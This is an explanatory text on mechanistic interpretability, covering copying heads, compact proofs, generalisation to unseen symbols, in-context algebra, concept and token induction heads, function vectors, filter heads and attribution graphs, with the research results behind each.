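Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. The OV table of such a head has large diagonal entries, so "Sally" raises the logit of "Sally" and "Bob" raises the logit of "Bob". The eigenvalue test for copying detects this without a search through billions of entries. The OV table maps certain weighted combinations of tokens to multiples of themselves, and the eigenvalues are those multiples. A random table would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but Elhage and colleagues found mostly positive ones in 10 of the 12 heads in their model. Because the table has low rank, it has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, which can be computed from a 64 × 64 matrix.

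A table of two tokens is enough to see why the test detects copying only on average:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet one of the tokens lowers its own logit by 1. A table's eigenvalues always add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. Here those entries are −1 for the first token and 4 for the second, so the sum is 3 despite the negative entry.

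The QK tables of these copying heads are much less general. The heads attend from a token only to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. On the Aunt Sally text, such a head could attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" because names often follow "Aunt", and it would do the same if the text had mentioned only "my cousin Sally". The OV circuit's operation works for many tokens, but the QK circuit depends on which pairs of tokens are common in English, so neither "general" nor "a lookup table" describes the whole head.

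### Measuring what a general description saves

"The head copies what it attends to" is a much shorter description than a table of 2.5 billion entries, but it might be less accurate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures this trade-off by turning descriptions of a model into mathematical proofs that the model is right at least a certain share of the time. A good description should make the proof shorter without lowering the guaranteed share too much.

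In one study, 151 models, each trained from a different random start, learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models had one layer with a single head and no MLP layer, and reached an average accuracy of 99.92%. All of them used roughly the same method. The head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of which number is in the last position, and copies what it attends to. The QK table is close to rank one, with each number's size as its key. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by 1.24 on average, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. Given 10, 20, 40 and 42, the head puts about 92% of its attention on 42. Given the harder case of 41, 41, 41 and 42, it puts only about 53% on 42, because the weights on the three 41s add up.

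The most obvious proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter one uses the separation between the QK and OV circuits. To show that the model is right on 5, 20, 42, 7, we only need to check simpler sequences made from the same numbers, such as 5, 5, 42, 7 and 20, 20, 42, 7. Attention produces a weighted average, so if the model outputs 42 when the first two numbers are both 5 and when they are both 20, it also outputs 42 when they are 5 and 20. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends on the size of the attended number and hardly on the last number.

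| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the QK and OV circuits | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Separating the two circuits reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next reduction is only by a factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

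The 70.2% is a worst-case guarantee, not the share of the model's behaviour that the description gets right. A proof has to allow for everything the description leaves out, so Gross and colleagues assume that the unexplained parts behave in the worst possible way, a method they call *pessimal ablation*. Small errors in several matrices may cancel out in the real model, but unless we know why, we have to assume that they add up. In one case, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the guarantee became worthless. The accuracy of the description still matters, since among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for models whose QK table was closer to rank one.

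They couldn't shorten the part about copying, and still had to multiply out the whole OV table and check it number by number. For numbers below about 7, the head doesn't reliably promote the attended number above all others. This hardly affects accuracy, because it matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000. It is therefore nearly right to say that the head in these models copies numbers from about 7 upwards, but false to say that it copies any number.

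Proofs of this kind can also rank competing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that learned a broader class of problems than clock arithmetic. Its new interpretation gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier interpretations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it assesses accuracy and simplicity together. Accuracy alone is easy to achieve with a full table, as is simplicity with a statement like "the model does maths".

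### Symbols that never occurred in training

The max-of-four models were trained on every number from 0 to 63, so high accuracy alone couldn't show whether they had learned a rule or 64 separate facts. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) tests models on symbols that did not appear in their training. Its tasks consist of templates with placeholders for the symbols. In one task, a short program sets one variable to 1 and another to −1, then prints one of them, and the model has to give the printed value. The test programs are the same except that all the variable names are new. The simplest task is to answer +1 for two equal symbols and −1 for two different ones. A model might be trained on AA, BB, AB and BA, then tested on CC and CD.

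A pure lookup table can't solve this. Training never adjusts the entries for C and D, so they still have their random starting values. A model that reliably gives the right answer must be using something that stays the same when the symbols change, and here that can only be which positions hold equal symbols. One can write this as a matrix with a 1 wherever two positions match:

$$AA,\ CC: \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad AB,\ CD: \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

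Attention can compute this matrix because it compares the vectors at different positions. A network made only of MLP layers, which takes in the whole string at once, has no such comparison built in. To such a network, two strings are similar if they have the same symbols in the same places. CC and CD have nothing in common with any training string, so the network has no basis for treating them differently. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that networks of this kind fail on new symbols however much data they train on. For transformers they proved the opposite. With high probability, the error on a new string is at most

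$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The diversity $\rho$ is 1 divided by the probability that the most common symbol appears in an example. With 1,000 equally common symbols and two placeholders, that probability is 2/1,000, so $\rho$ is 500. Both terms have to become small. A million examples that use the same five names reduce the first term but not the second.

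The proof covers a very wide one-layer transformer in which training changes only the final weights. The experiments used ordinary small transformers, tested on 100 symbols that didn't appear in training. The loss on these symbols fell as the number of training examples and symbols grew, but good results required surprisingly many of both for such a simple task. In a modified version, each head has one extra trainable number $a$, and its QK matrix $W_{QK}$ is replaced by $W_{QK} + aI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This raises the score wherever two positions hold the same vector, which gives the head a matching operation that works for any symbol. With this change, the models needed about a tenth of the data on several tasks.

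Copying turned out to be harder. Here the model gets a symbol D that it has never seen and has to output D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, when the vectors have many dimensions, training on other symbols doesn't at first reduce the loss on D. Each training example changes the OV matrix only along the direction of its own symbol, and the vector for D is almost at right angles to those directions. Such a model learns a list of the form "A gives A, B gives B", so it would pass a copying test that used only the symbols in that list. With few dimensions and many training symbols, the training vectors cover every direction, so the vector for D is a mixture of familiar ones and copying carries over more easily. This agrees with the low-rank argument, since a model with less room has to share more of it between symbols. Giving each head an extra number $b$ and replacing $W_{OV}$ with $W_{OV}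 + bI$ also removes the failure, because $bI$ passes on any vector unchanged except for scale.

A model that fails on new symbols may have no rule, or it may have a rule for recognising a pattern but be unable to output a symbol it hasn't met before. Comparing the two kinds of task can distinguish these cases, since answering +1 or −1 doesn't require the model to output a new symbol. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026) extends the guarantee to tasks in which the model assigns strings to categories, and treats copying as a separate difficulty. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that randomised embeddings can help models generalise to unseen variables in step-by-step reasoning.

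Success on unseen symbols rules out a table over symbols, but the model might still have a table over templates, with "two equal symbols" in one row and "two different symbols" in another. The proof works somewhat like that, because the answer to a new string is approximately the average answer to the training strings from the same template. A model could pass this test perfectly and fail on a template it has never seen.

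### Symbols whose meaning changes from text to text

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) used only 16 symbols, all familiar from training, but changed what they meant in every text. The task was to multiply elements of a *group*. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into a third and satisfies certain laws. Examples are adding hours on a clock and combining the rotations and reflections of a square. Each text consists of facts such as "kc = f" and "dp = p", and the model has to complete the last one. In the next text, "k" stands for something else, so "kc" may equal "b".

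A lookup table from pairs of symbols to answers would not work here, because the same pair has different answers in different texts. The models also could not memorise every assignment of symbols, because there are about 519 million ways to assign 16 symbols to a group of eight elements, and the models usually learned the task from fewer than ten million texts.

The main model had four layers with eight heads each. To rule out simple copying, Todd and colleagues tested it on texts in which neither the final fact nor its reverse, such as "ck" for "kc", appeared earlier. A model of this size got 99.4% of these right. It was also nearly perfect on groups of eight elements that it had never trained on. Todd and colleagues then built texts of 50 facts each that only one particular rule could solve.

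| Rule | How it gives an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | "kc = f" appeared earlier, so kc is f | 100% |
| Reversed copying | "ck = f" appeared earlier, so kc is f | 98% |
| Identity | "dc = c" shows that d changes nothing, so dp is p | 99% |
| Cancellation | rule out every answer that another fact excludes | 97% |
| Associativity | combine several facts to derive a new one | 60% |

Activation patching showed that copying depends mainly on one head in the last layer, head 3.6. Todd and colleagues took its output from texts where copying was possible and inserted it into texts where it wasn't. This raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head does the reversed copying, even in groups where kc and ck can be different, such as the symmetries of a square. On such groups, the symbol it promoted most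 strongly was the one it attended to most in 97% of cases, although that symbol was the right answer in only 32.5%. These mistakes show that the head finds a fact with the same two symbols and copies its result, whether or not kc and ck are equal.

For the identity rule, head 3.1 promotes both symbols in the question. Head 3.6 attends to earlier facts that reveal the identity element and lowers that element's logit, which leaves the other symbol as the answer. In the other situation, head 3.6 raises the logit of the symbol it attends to. In the previous section's terms, the same component performs a different operation in each case.

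Todd and colleagues also triggered the identity rule artificially. They found a direction in the activations that separates questions with an identity element from the rest, whatever the symbols and the group. When they shifted the activations for 5,000 other questions in that direction, the model answered with one of the two symbols in the question 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false fact suggesting that the symbol on the left was the identity, the model chose the symbol on the right 96.1% of the time. When the false fact instead suggested that the symbol on the right was the identity, the model chose the one on the left 79.6% of the time.

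Cancellation rules out answers because, in a group, multiplying an element by two different elements never gives the same result. Suppose a group has the elements a, b and c, and the question is "bc =". If "bb = c" appeared earlier, the answer can't be c. If "cc = b" appeared as well, it can't be b, so it must be a. Two heads help rule out answers by lowering the logits of the symbols they attend to. Head 3.2 attends mostly to the results of facts with the same left symbol as the question, and head 3.4 mostly to the results of those with the same right symbol.

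Tests on other mathematical structures show roughly how far this rule reaches. *Quasigroups*, on which the model had never trained, obey the cancellation law but not all the other laws of groups. The model got at most 50% of the held-out questions right overall, but its accuracy reached 100% with around 50 facts on those that cancellation alone can solve. So the cancellation rule it learned on groups also works on other structures where the relevant law holds. On *magmas*, where no law needs to hold, accuracy was near zero. Without any law, the other facts don't determine the missing answer, so no rule could find it, and the low accuracy isn't evidence of a lookup table.

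Todd and colleagues showed that rules can carry over to new groups. However, all 16 symbols occurred in training, so the heads could still match them using 16 learned entries, one for each symbol. The experiments with new symbols by Boix-Adserà and colleagues would exclude this explanation, but they kept the templates fixed.

The mechanisms also differ from those in the clock-arithmetic networks of the previous section, which placed numbers on a circle. Todd and colleagues attribute the difference to the training task. A network can store something about 5 in a symbol's vector if the symbol always means 5, but here the meanings changed with every text, so the network had to rely on how the symbols related to one another. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn operations that don't depend on fixed meanings, but it is limited evidence about ordinary language models, because the training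 task could hardly be solved any other way.

### What changes in larger models

In a larger model, only the heads in the first layer read tokens directly. Later heads read what earlier layers have written, and because each MLP layer includes a non-linear step, multiplying the matrices together doesn't give a table. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) adapts the idea to GPT-2 small by looking for pairs of features instead of pairs of tokens. In the first layer, it found a feature that becomes active at words like "then" when they come after words like "If". A few feature pairs approximated what the attention heads computed fairly well, and more pairs improved the approximation.

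Another problem with compact proofs is that researchers have had to write them by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main obstacle to using them on larger models. It tries to derive proofs from a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and breaks a model's activations down into features. Even if that works, the proofs will still have to account for small errors that might add up over many layers.

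Almost every token in a language model's vocabulary occurs in its training data and already has associations, so it is hard to test the model on a symbol that has none. The theory doesn't cover such models either, but two findings by Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that matching and copying are useful on ordinary text as well. First, some heads in a trained GPT-2 have matrices with strong diagonals, which resemble the $aI$ and $bI$ that they added to small models. Second, they trained GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text with these two extra numbers in each head, which added 288 numbers to a model of 117 million weights. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, was lower than without them, falling from 64.00 to 60.46 on a smaller dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one.

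*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for abstract variables in large models trained on ordinary text. It identified heads that turn tokens into something like variables, and other heads that operate on these variables. But the outputs of both kinds of head contained some information about the specific tokens in the problem.

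## Removing and patching heads: copying tokens and copying words

Researchers can rarely give a large model a symbol that wasn't in its training data, but they can remove or patch its heads and see which tasks it does worse on. The induction head is the standard example of a general operation, but it copies one token at a time, and some copying can't work that way. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, "pommes de terre" is four tokens and "potatoes" is two, so a model can't translate one into the other by matching them token by token.

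"The Dual-Route Model of Induction" proposes that models also have *concept induction heads*, which copy a whole word at once and work in parallel with *token induction heads*. The idea comes from research on reading. People can sound out a word letter by letter or recognise it whole, and patients with deep dyslexia can no longer sound words out. One such patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". A model without its token heads should make similar mistakes, keeping the meaning but changing the wording.

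### Two scores for copying

Suppose a tokenizer splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals", and the word is about to be repeated. A head that copies single tokens should make "card" more probable, while a head that copies the whole word should also carry information about "inals", which comes one step later. Feucht and colleagues tested each head for this as follows.

1. The clean text contains random tokens, then "cardinals", a line break, the same random tokens again, and "card".
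2. The corrupted text has the same second half but other random tokens in the first half, so it contains no "cardinals" to copy.
3. The experimenter takes one head's output at the last random token of the clean text and inserts it at the same place in the corrupted text.
4. The score is the rise in the probability of "inals" after "card".

The patch goes in one position before the prediction that it might help. It can only help if later layers carry part of the head's output forward, so a rise suggests that the output already contained the rest of the word. For head $h$ in layer $l$, averaged over a set $C$ of multi-token words $c = c_1 c_2 \dots$, the score is

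$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\bigl(P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\bigr)$$

The score for token copying uses strings of random tokens $r = r_1 r_2 \dots$ in place of words, and measures the very next token:

$$\text{TokenCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\bigl(P_{\text{patched}}(r_1) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r_1)\bigr)$$

The words were 1,024 names and other subjects, such as "Paul Chambers", from a dataset of facts. The models were Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. They are similar in size, but Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the others on between 2 and more than 15 trillion.

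The two scores are mostly high for different heads. They correlate negatively in three of the models and not at all in Llama-3-8b. Concept heads cluster in the early-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more often in late layers. To check that concept heads don't just copy any run of tokens, Feucht and colleagues also measured effects on the second token of the random strings. The largest of these effects were at most a third as large as those for words.

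However, all of these effects are tiny. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the later token by 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point, which was ten times the effect of the next head. The scores can be used to rank heads, but they are weak evidence of how much the model relies on them.

### Where each kind of head attends

Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word, its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane". Earlier studies found that models gather the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token. This makes sense because the model reads from left to right and has the whole word only when it reaches "ane".

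In Llama-2-7b, a head's token copying score correlates with its attention to the next token at $r = 0.63$, and its concept copying score correlates with its attention to the end of the next word at $r = 0.44$. The other models also show significant correlations. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between heads. One reason may be that attention spreads over the word, since "window" and "p" are already enough to suggest "windowpane".

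Some heads copy both tokens and words. Head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2) has the third-highest token copying score in Llama-2-7b but also attends to the ends of words, and the concept head 13.23 gives some attention to next tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whatever its size. In OLMo, some of the top concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, so concept heads may develop from token copying heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

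### What fails without them

For the ablations, the models had to complete vocabulary lists. A text gives ten words, then starts a parallel list of their translations, and the model has to supply the last one. In other versions the second list contains synonyms, antonyms, the same words in capitals, or an exact copy of the first list, made either of English words or of nonsense strings. Feucht and colleagues mean-ablated more and more of the highest-scoring heads, with these results in Llama-2-7b:

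| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | fails | unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | largely unaffected | accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |

English words survive either ablation because a model can copy them by spelling or by meaning.

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, although removing concept heads from OLMo also damaged nonsense copying. Pythia fits the pattern less well. Removing its concept heads hurt tasks that involve meaning more than the others, as expected, but removing its token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of head may still be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on much less text. This is plausible but rests on a single model.

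The analogy with dyslexia held up best when the models had to repeat whole sentences. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b changed "in many cases" to "many times" and dropped "not without pleasure", but kept the rest of the meaning. Llama-3-8b turned a four-line Python loop into a single line that does the same thing. None of the other models produced correct code with the same ablation. Pythia's version of the sentence bore little relation to the original until the experimenters ablated only 16 heads. When given a plain list of English words, OLMo and Pythia failed to repeat any of them. Ablating token heads therefore leads to paraphrase only when the remaining heads are enough to preserve the meaning, and often they are not.

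### What concept heads output

Patching can test whether concept heads move a word or a meaning. Feucht and colleagues used one prompt for translating the Spanish "niño" (child) into Italian and another for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. They took the outputs of Llama-2-7b's top 80 concept heads at the end of the first prompt and inserted them at the end of the second. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child", though we would expect Italian if the heads had carried the Italian word. Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, reports a success rate of almost 40%, close to the model's normal accuracy when it translates from Japanese to Chinese.

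The weights also support this conclusion. Feucht and colleagues added up the OV matrices of the top concept heads to get a single matrix, which they call the *concept lens*. They multiplied the vector at "inals" by this matrix and converted the result into tokens. The tokens related to sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on which kind of cardinal the text was about.

Feucht also used the lens for word arithmetic, in which the vector for "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" should be close to the vector for "Beijing". The lens didn't isolate the small set of directions reserved for meaning that was hoped for. The matrix isn't low-rank, and keeping only its strongest directions didn't improve the arithmetic. "These heads move meaning" describes their effect well, but nobody has found a compact subspace that accounts for it.

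### One operation on two sizes of operand, or two operations?

Both kinds of head can be described as copying what came next last time, but they differ in the kind of operand they copy as well as its length. Token heads handle spelling, while concept heads handle meaning. If length were the only difference, it should disappear for words that are a single token long. Feucht and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b and found that the difference shrank, but removing concept heads still hurt translation more than exact copying.

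"Copy" is also a poor name for what concept heads do, because the model needs them to produce antonyms, where the right answer is a different word. "Fetch the meaning of the next word" fits better. Something else must determine what the model does with that meaning.

Copying tokens and copying words are two operations if a single operation must use the same components or the same attention role, though a few heads fall in between. At a more abstract level, they are one operation, which finds the matching place in the earlier text and copies what was there. Only the more detailed description predicts which tasks fail after an ablation, but the more abstract one might help explain how a token head could turn into a concept head during training.

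Even copying a single token covers more than one procedure, because "copy what followed last time" doesn't specify which earlier time, and induction heads differ in which they attend to. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare seven times in a row and examined induction heads in one layer. One attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the words in the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

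### Function vectors

If concept heads supply the meaning "child", other components have to supply "in Chinese". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, had already found heads that seem to play this role. They gave models several worked examples of a task, such as words with their antonyms, followed by a new word. They found that a small number of heads carried a compact representation of the task, which they called a *function vector*. When they added this vector to the residual stream in a text without any examples, the model tended to perform the task anyway, even in ordinary prose that looked nothing like the original list.

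The vectors often contained information about the range of possible answers as well as a rule, but that information alone wasn't enough to rebuild a working vector. Adding two vectors to combine their tasks worked only partly. The method is still in use. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tries to build a function vector for understanding negated sentences and tests it on sentences that weren't among the examples.

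Feucht and colleagues compared function vector heads with concept heads by patching both between the same translation texts. When they inserted head outputs from a French–English text into a German–Russian one, the concept heads changed which word Llama-2-7b translated, and the function vector heads changed the language of the answer from Russian to English. This comes close to swapping the operand and the operation separately. But it didn't work for every pair of languages. Patching function vector heads from a Spanish–Italian text into a Japanese–Chinese one didn't make the model answer in Italian. Also, in both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score had the highest function vector score, so the two groups aren't cleanly separate.

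### Filter heads

A function vector covers a whole task. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) looked for the narrower criterion a model uses to select an item from a list. They worked mainly with Llama-70B. A typical prompt contained the list "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" followed by a request for the fruit. At the last token, certain heads in the middle layers attended to "Peach".

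Sen Sharma and colleagues saved a head's query vector at that token and inserted it into a text with a different list and a question about vehicles. The key vectors, one for each position, still came from the new list. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the new list's fruit, although a query that stood for "Peach" should have matched nothing there.

Changing one head seldom changed the answer, because others compensated. They therefore trained a mask that selected a small set of heads to patch together, 79 for this task, or less than 2% of the total. They counted a success if the model then ranked the new list's fruit above every other item. The same 79 heads also worked for other kinds of question:

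| Criterion | Success |
|---|---|
| Type of object ("find the fruit") | 86% |
| Profession ("find the actor") | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Nationality | 50% |
| Rhyme | 4% |

Three further tests support the claim that the query encodes a criterion.

- When the first list contained no fruit at all, the patch still succeeded 80% of the time, so the query can't just be a record of the answer.
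- Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model select an item that was either, in 65% of cases.
- When the experimenters also exchanged the keys of two items in the new list, the model chose the wrong one of the two 78% of the time. This confirms that the keys carry what the items are.

The criterion also carried over to lists in other formats and languages, but not to rhymes. These heads therefore select by meaning and not by just any property. The model must find rhymes by other means, since all the scores come from questions it had answered correctly.

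The filter heads are also needed for only some tasks. Without them, accuracy fell to 22.5% for picking one item and to 0.4% for multiple-choice questions, but it stayed at 90% for counting the matching items and at 99% for saying whether there was one. Queries transferred poorly to and from questions about the first or last matching item, which suggests that the queries mix the criterion with the rest of the instruction.

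Patching the queries hardly ever worked when the question came before the list, although Llama-70B was right 99.3% of the time in either order. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that a model that has already read the question can mark the item that answers it while reading the list, and later retrieve that item. To test this, they replaced the vectors at the items with vectors for the same words from a neutral text, which would erase any mark. Accuracy fell to 46% with the question first and stayed at 96% with the question last. They then planted a mark by taking an item's vectors from a text whose question it did answer. With the question first, the model chose that item, although it didn't answer either of the other questions involved.

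So one model has two procedures for the same task, and the order of the text affects which one dominates. Queries taken from question-first texts still had some effect when inserted into question-last texts, so the two procedures run partly in parallel. The description "selects the fruit" is true in both cases but doesn't specify the procedure.

For the model as a whole, the operation is "is it a fruit?" and the operand is "Peach". For a filter head, however, that question is also an input, and the operation is matching it with the items.

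### Heads that track roles

The names of fruits and actors still have meanings that a model learned in training. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Yukang Yang and others, used a task in which meaning doesn't help. The model sees two examples of an ABA pattern made of random tokens, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and then has to complete "ks ixe" with "ks". Other texts use the pattern ABB. Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of these right.

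One patching experiment in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* kept the token fixed and changed its role. The sequences "iac ilege iac" and "ilege iac iac" both end in "iac", but it repeats the opening token in the first sequence and the middle token in the second. Because the final token is the same in both, a patch at that position that changes the model's answer from "ks" to "ixe" must have carried the role. A second experiment kept the pattern and exchanged the tokens. Together, the two experiments revealed three groups of heads.

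- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, attend from the last token of each example to its earlier copy and output its role, A or B.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, attend to the ends of the examples and predict which role comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the unfinished example and output it.

Ablating the highest-scoring heads in any group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while ablating control heads had the same effect only once nearly all the heads in the model were removed. A classifier trained to distinguish ABA from ABB using the outputs of the first two groups was still more than 98% accurate on texts made of completely different tokens. So although those outputs contain traces of token identity, they also represent a token's role independently of its identity.

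Among 13 models, all those from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families had the three groups of heads, but the GPT-2 models showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads and also did poorly on the task. The three stages reappeared in analogies between strings of letters and between words. In word analogies, however, different heads carried out the stages for different relations. A head's importance for one relation was a poor predictor of its importance for another, and some of the correlations were negative.

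Symbolic induction heads are mostly different from the usual induction heads, as the scores for the two correlate at only 0.11. Symbolic induction scores correlate at 0.86 with function vector scores, so for this task, the heads that one study describes as carrying a task are probably the same heads that another describes as predicting the next role.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on a similar task with one example per text. Symbol abstraction heads developed again, but the other two groups did not. Instead, the models applied the pattern by gradually rotating the vector at the final position, so that the right token ended up where the output layer reads it.

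They also made some tokens appear only as A or only as B during training. To test whether a model represented roles, they shifted the activations at the end of the example from the average for one pattern to the average for the other, and counted how often the answer changed to match. The answer changed in 98% of cases when tokens could play either role in training, but in almost none when every token had a fixed role. Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on ordinary test texts, so accuracy alone couldn't show which of them tracked roles and which had learned a separate response to each token.

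### The same heads in different tasks

If heads carry out general operations, unrelated tasks should use some of the same heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the IOI task with one in which the model names the colour of an object. The tasks have no obvious linguistic overlap, but both require the model to pick one candidate and suppress the others. The two circuits shared about 78% of their heads and worked in largely the same way.

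This is good evidence for general-purpose parts, but a head used in both tasks doesn't necessarily do the same thing in each. In the small algebra models, a single head promoted the symbol it attended to in some texts and suppressed it in others. General-purpose heads also aren't interchangeable. When Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the queries of 79 function vector heads instead of those of the filter heads, the patch worked in only 0.2% of cases. The success rate was 8% for concept induction heads and 0% for token induction heads.

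### What removal can and can't establish

An ablation can show that a model needs certain heads for a certain task and format. An ablation that has no effect supports a weaker conclusion. For example, a model can still copy English text after losing either its token heads or its concept heads, but both may still contribute to copying when they are intact.

Two ablations with opposite effects are stronger evidence than one. If researchers knew only that removing token heads damaged nonsense copying, nonsense might just be the harder task and fail first after any damage. Difficulty can't explain why removing concept heads has the opposite effect. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning, and the case for two routes in reading grew stronger once they had described patients who could read only by sounding words out. The argument is weaker in Pythia, where removing token heads hurts both kinds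 of task.

But removing a head doesn't show what it computes. When Feucht and colleagues removed the function vector heads, translation suffered much as it did without the concept heads, so by removal alone both groups would be "translation heads". Patching showed that the concept heads affect which word the model translates, while the function vector heads affect which language it writes in.

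## Tracing features: swapping the operation, the operand and the language

Patching a head replaces its whole output, which may contain several kinds of information. Features are smaller units, so swapping them can be more precise. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) swapped features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it computed the opposite of a word. They divided the computation into an operation (taking the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language, and tried to replace each one without changing the other two.

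### Attribution graphs

To find the right features, they built *attribution graphs*, which show how the features active on one text affect each other and the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

1. Researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers using features. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but typically only about a hundred are active at any position.
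2. They run the model on a text and put these features in place of the MLP layers. The imitation isn't exact, so they add error terms to make up the difference. They also hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run.
3. They draw a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely next token. An edge records how much one node directly contributes to another.
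4. They remove the nodes and edges that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Then they group similar features by hand.

If a feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its edge to a later feature $t$ has the strength $a_s w_{s \to t}$. Because the attention weights are fixed, the total input to $t$ is just the sum of its edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

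Suppose a "Sally" feature has an activation of 3, and one head connects it to a "say Sally" feature at the end of the text. With an attention weight of 1, the head's OV circuit would pass on 0.5 per unit of activation. If the head's attention weight on "Sally" is 0.8, $w$ is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the edge is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The graph includes the 0.8 as a constant and doesn't explain it.

A graph describes the model with the transcoder in it, which might reach the same output by different steps than the original does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model. They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and the antonym study is one of the successes.

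### The three swaps

The model had to complete "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were similar. Shared features for smallness and oppositeness led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the text and helped select the right word.

Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three texts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. So the model represented much the same things in each language, but the features that influenced its answer differed more. The figure of 10 may understate the overlap, because a feature isn't counted if it falls just below the pruning threshold in one language.

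| Part | Features removed | Features put in | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "antonym", in the middle layers at the last token | "synonym", from an English text | a synonym of "small" in the original language |
| Operand | the size of "small", in early layers at that word | the heat of "hot", from an English text | the opposite of "hot" in the original language |
| Language | signs of the current language, in the first layers at the last token | signs of another language | the opposite of "small" in the other language |

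The synonym and heat features came from English texts but also worked in French and Chinese, so they can't simply stand for English words.

The operation swap, however, began to work only when the synonym features were set to about 4 times their activation on a text that calls for a synonym. This threshold was similar in all three languages. Lindsey and colleagues used 6 times that activation, which they call an unnatural strength. Such high activation may have been necessary because they had found only some of the features for each operation, and the ones they missed still represented "opposite". But an intervention this strong could also take the model outside its normal range, where its components might do things they never do on real text.

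After the operation swap, the "say large" features became weaker, as expected, while the features for "small" stayed the same. We learn little from this lack of change, because the "small" features sit at an earlier token, which a change at the last token can't affect. The model's answers are better evidence.

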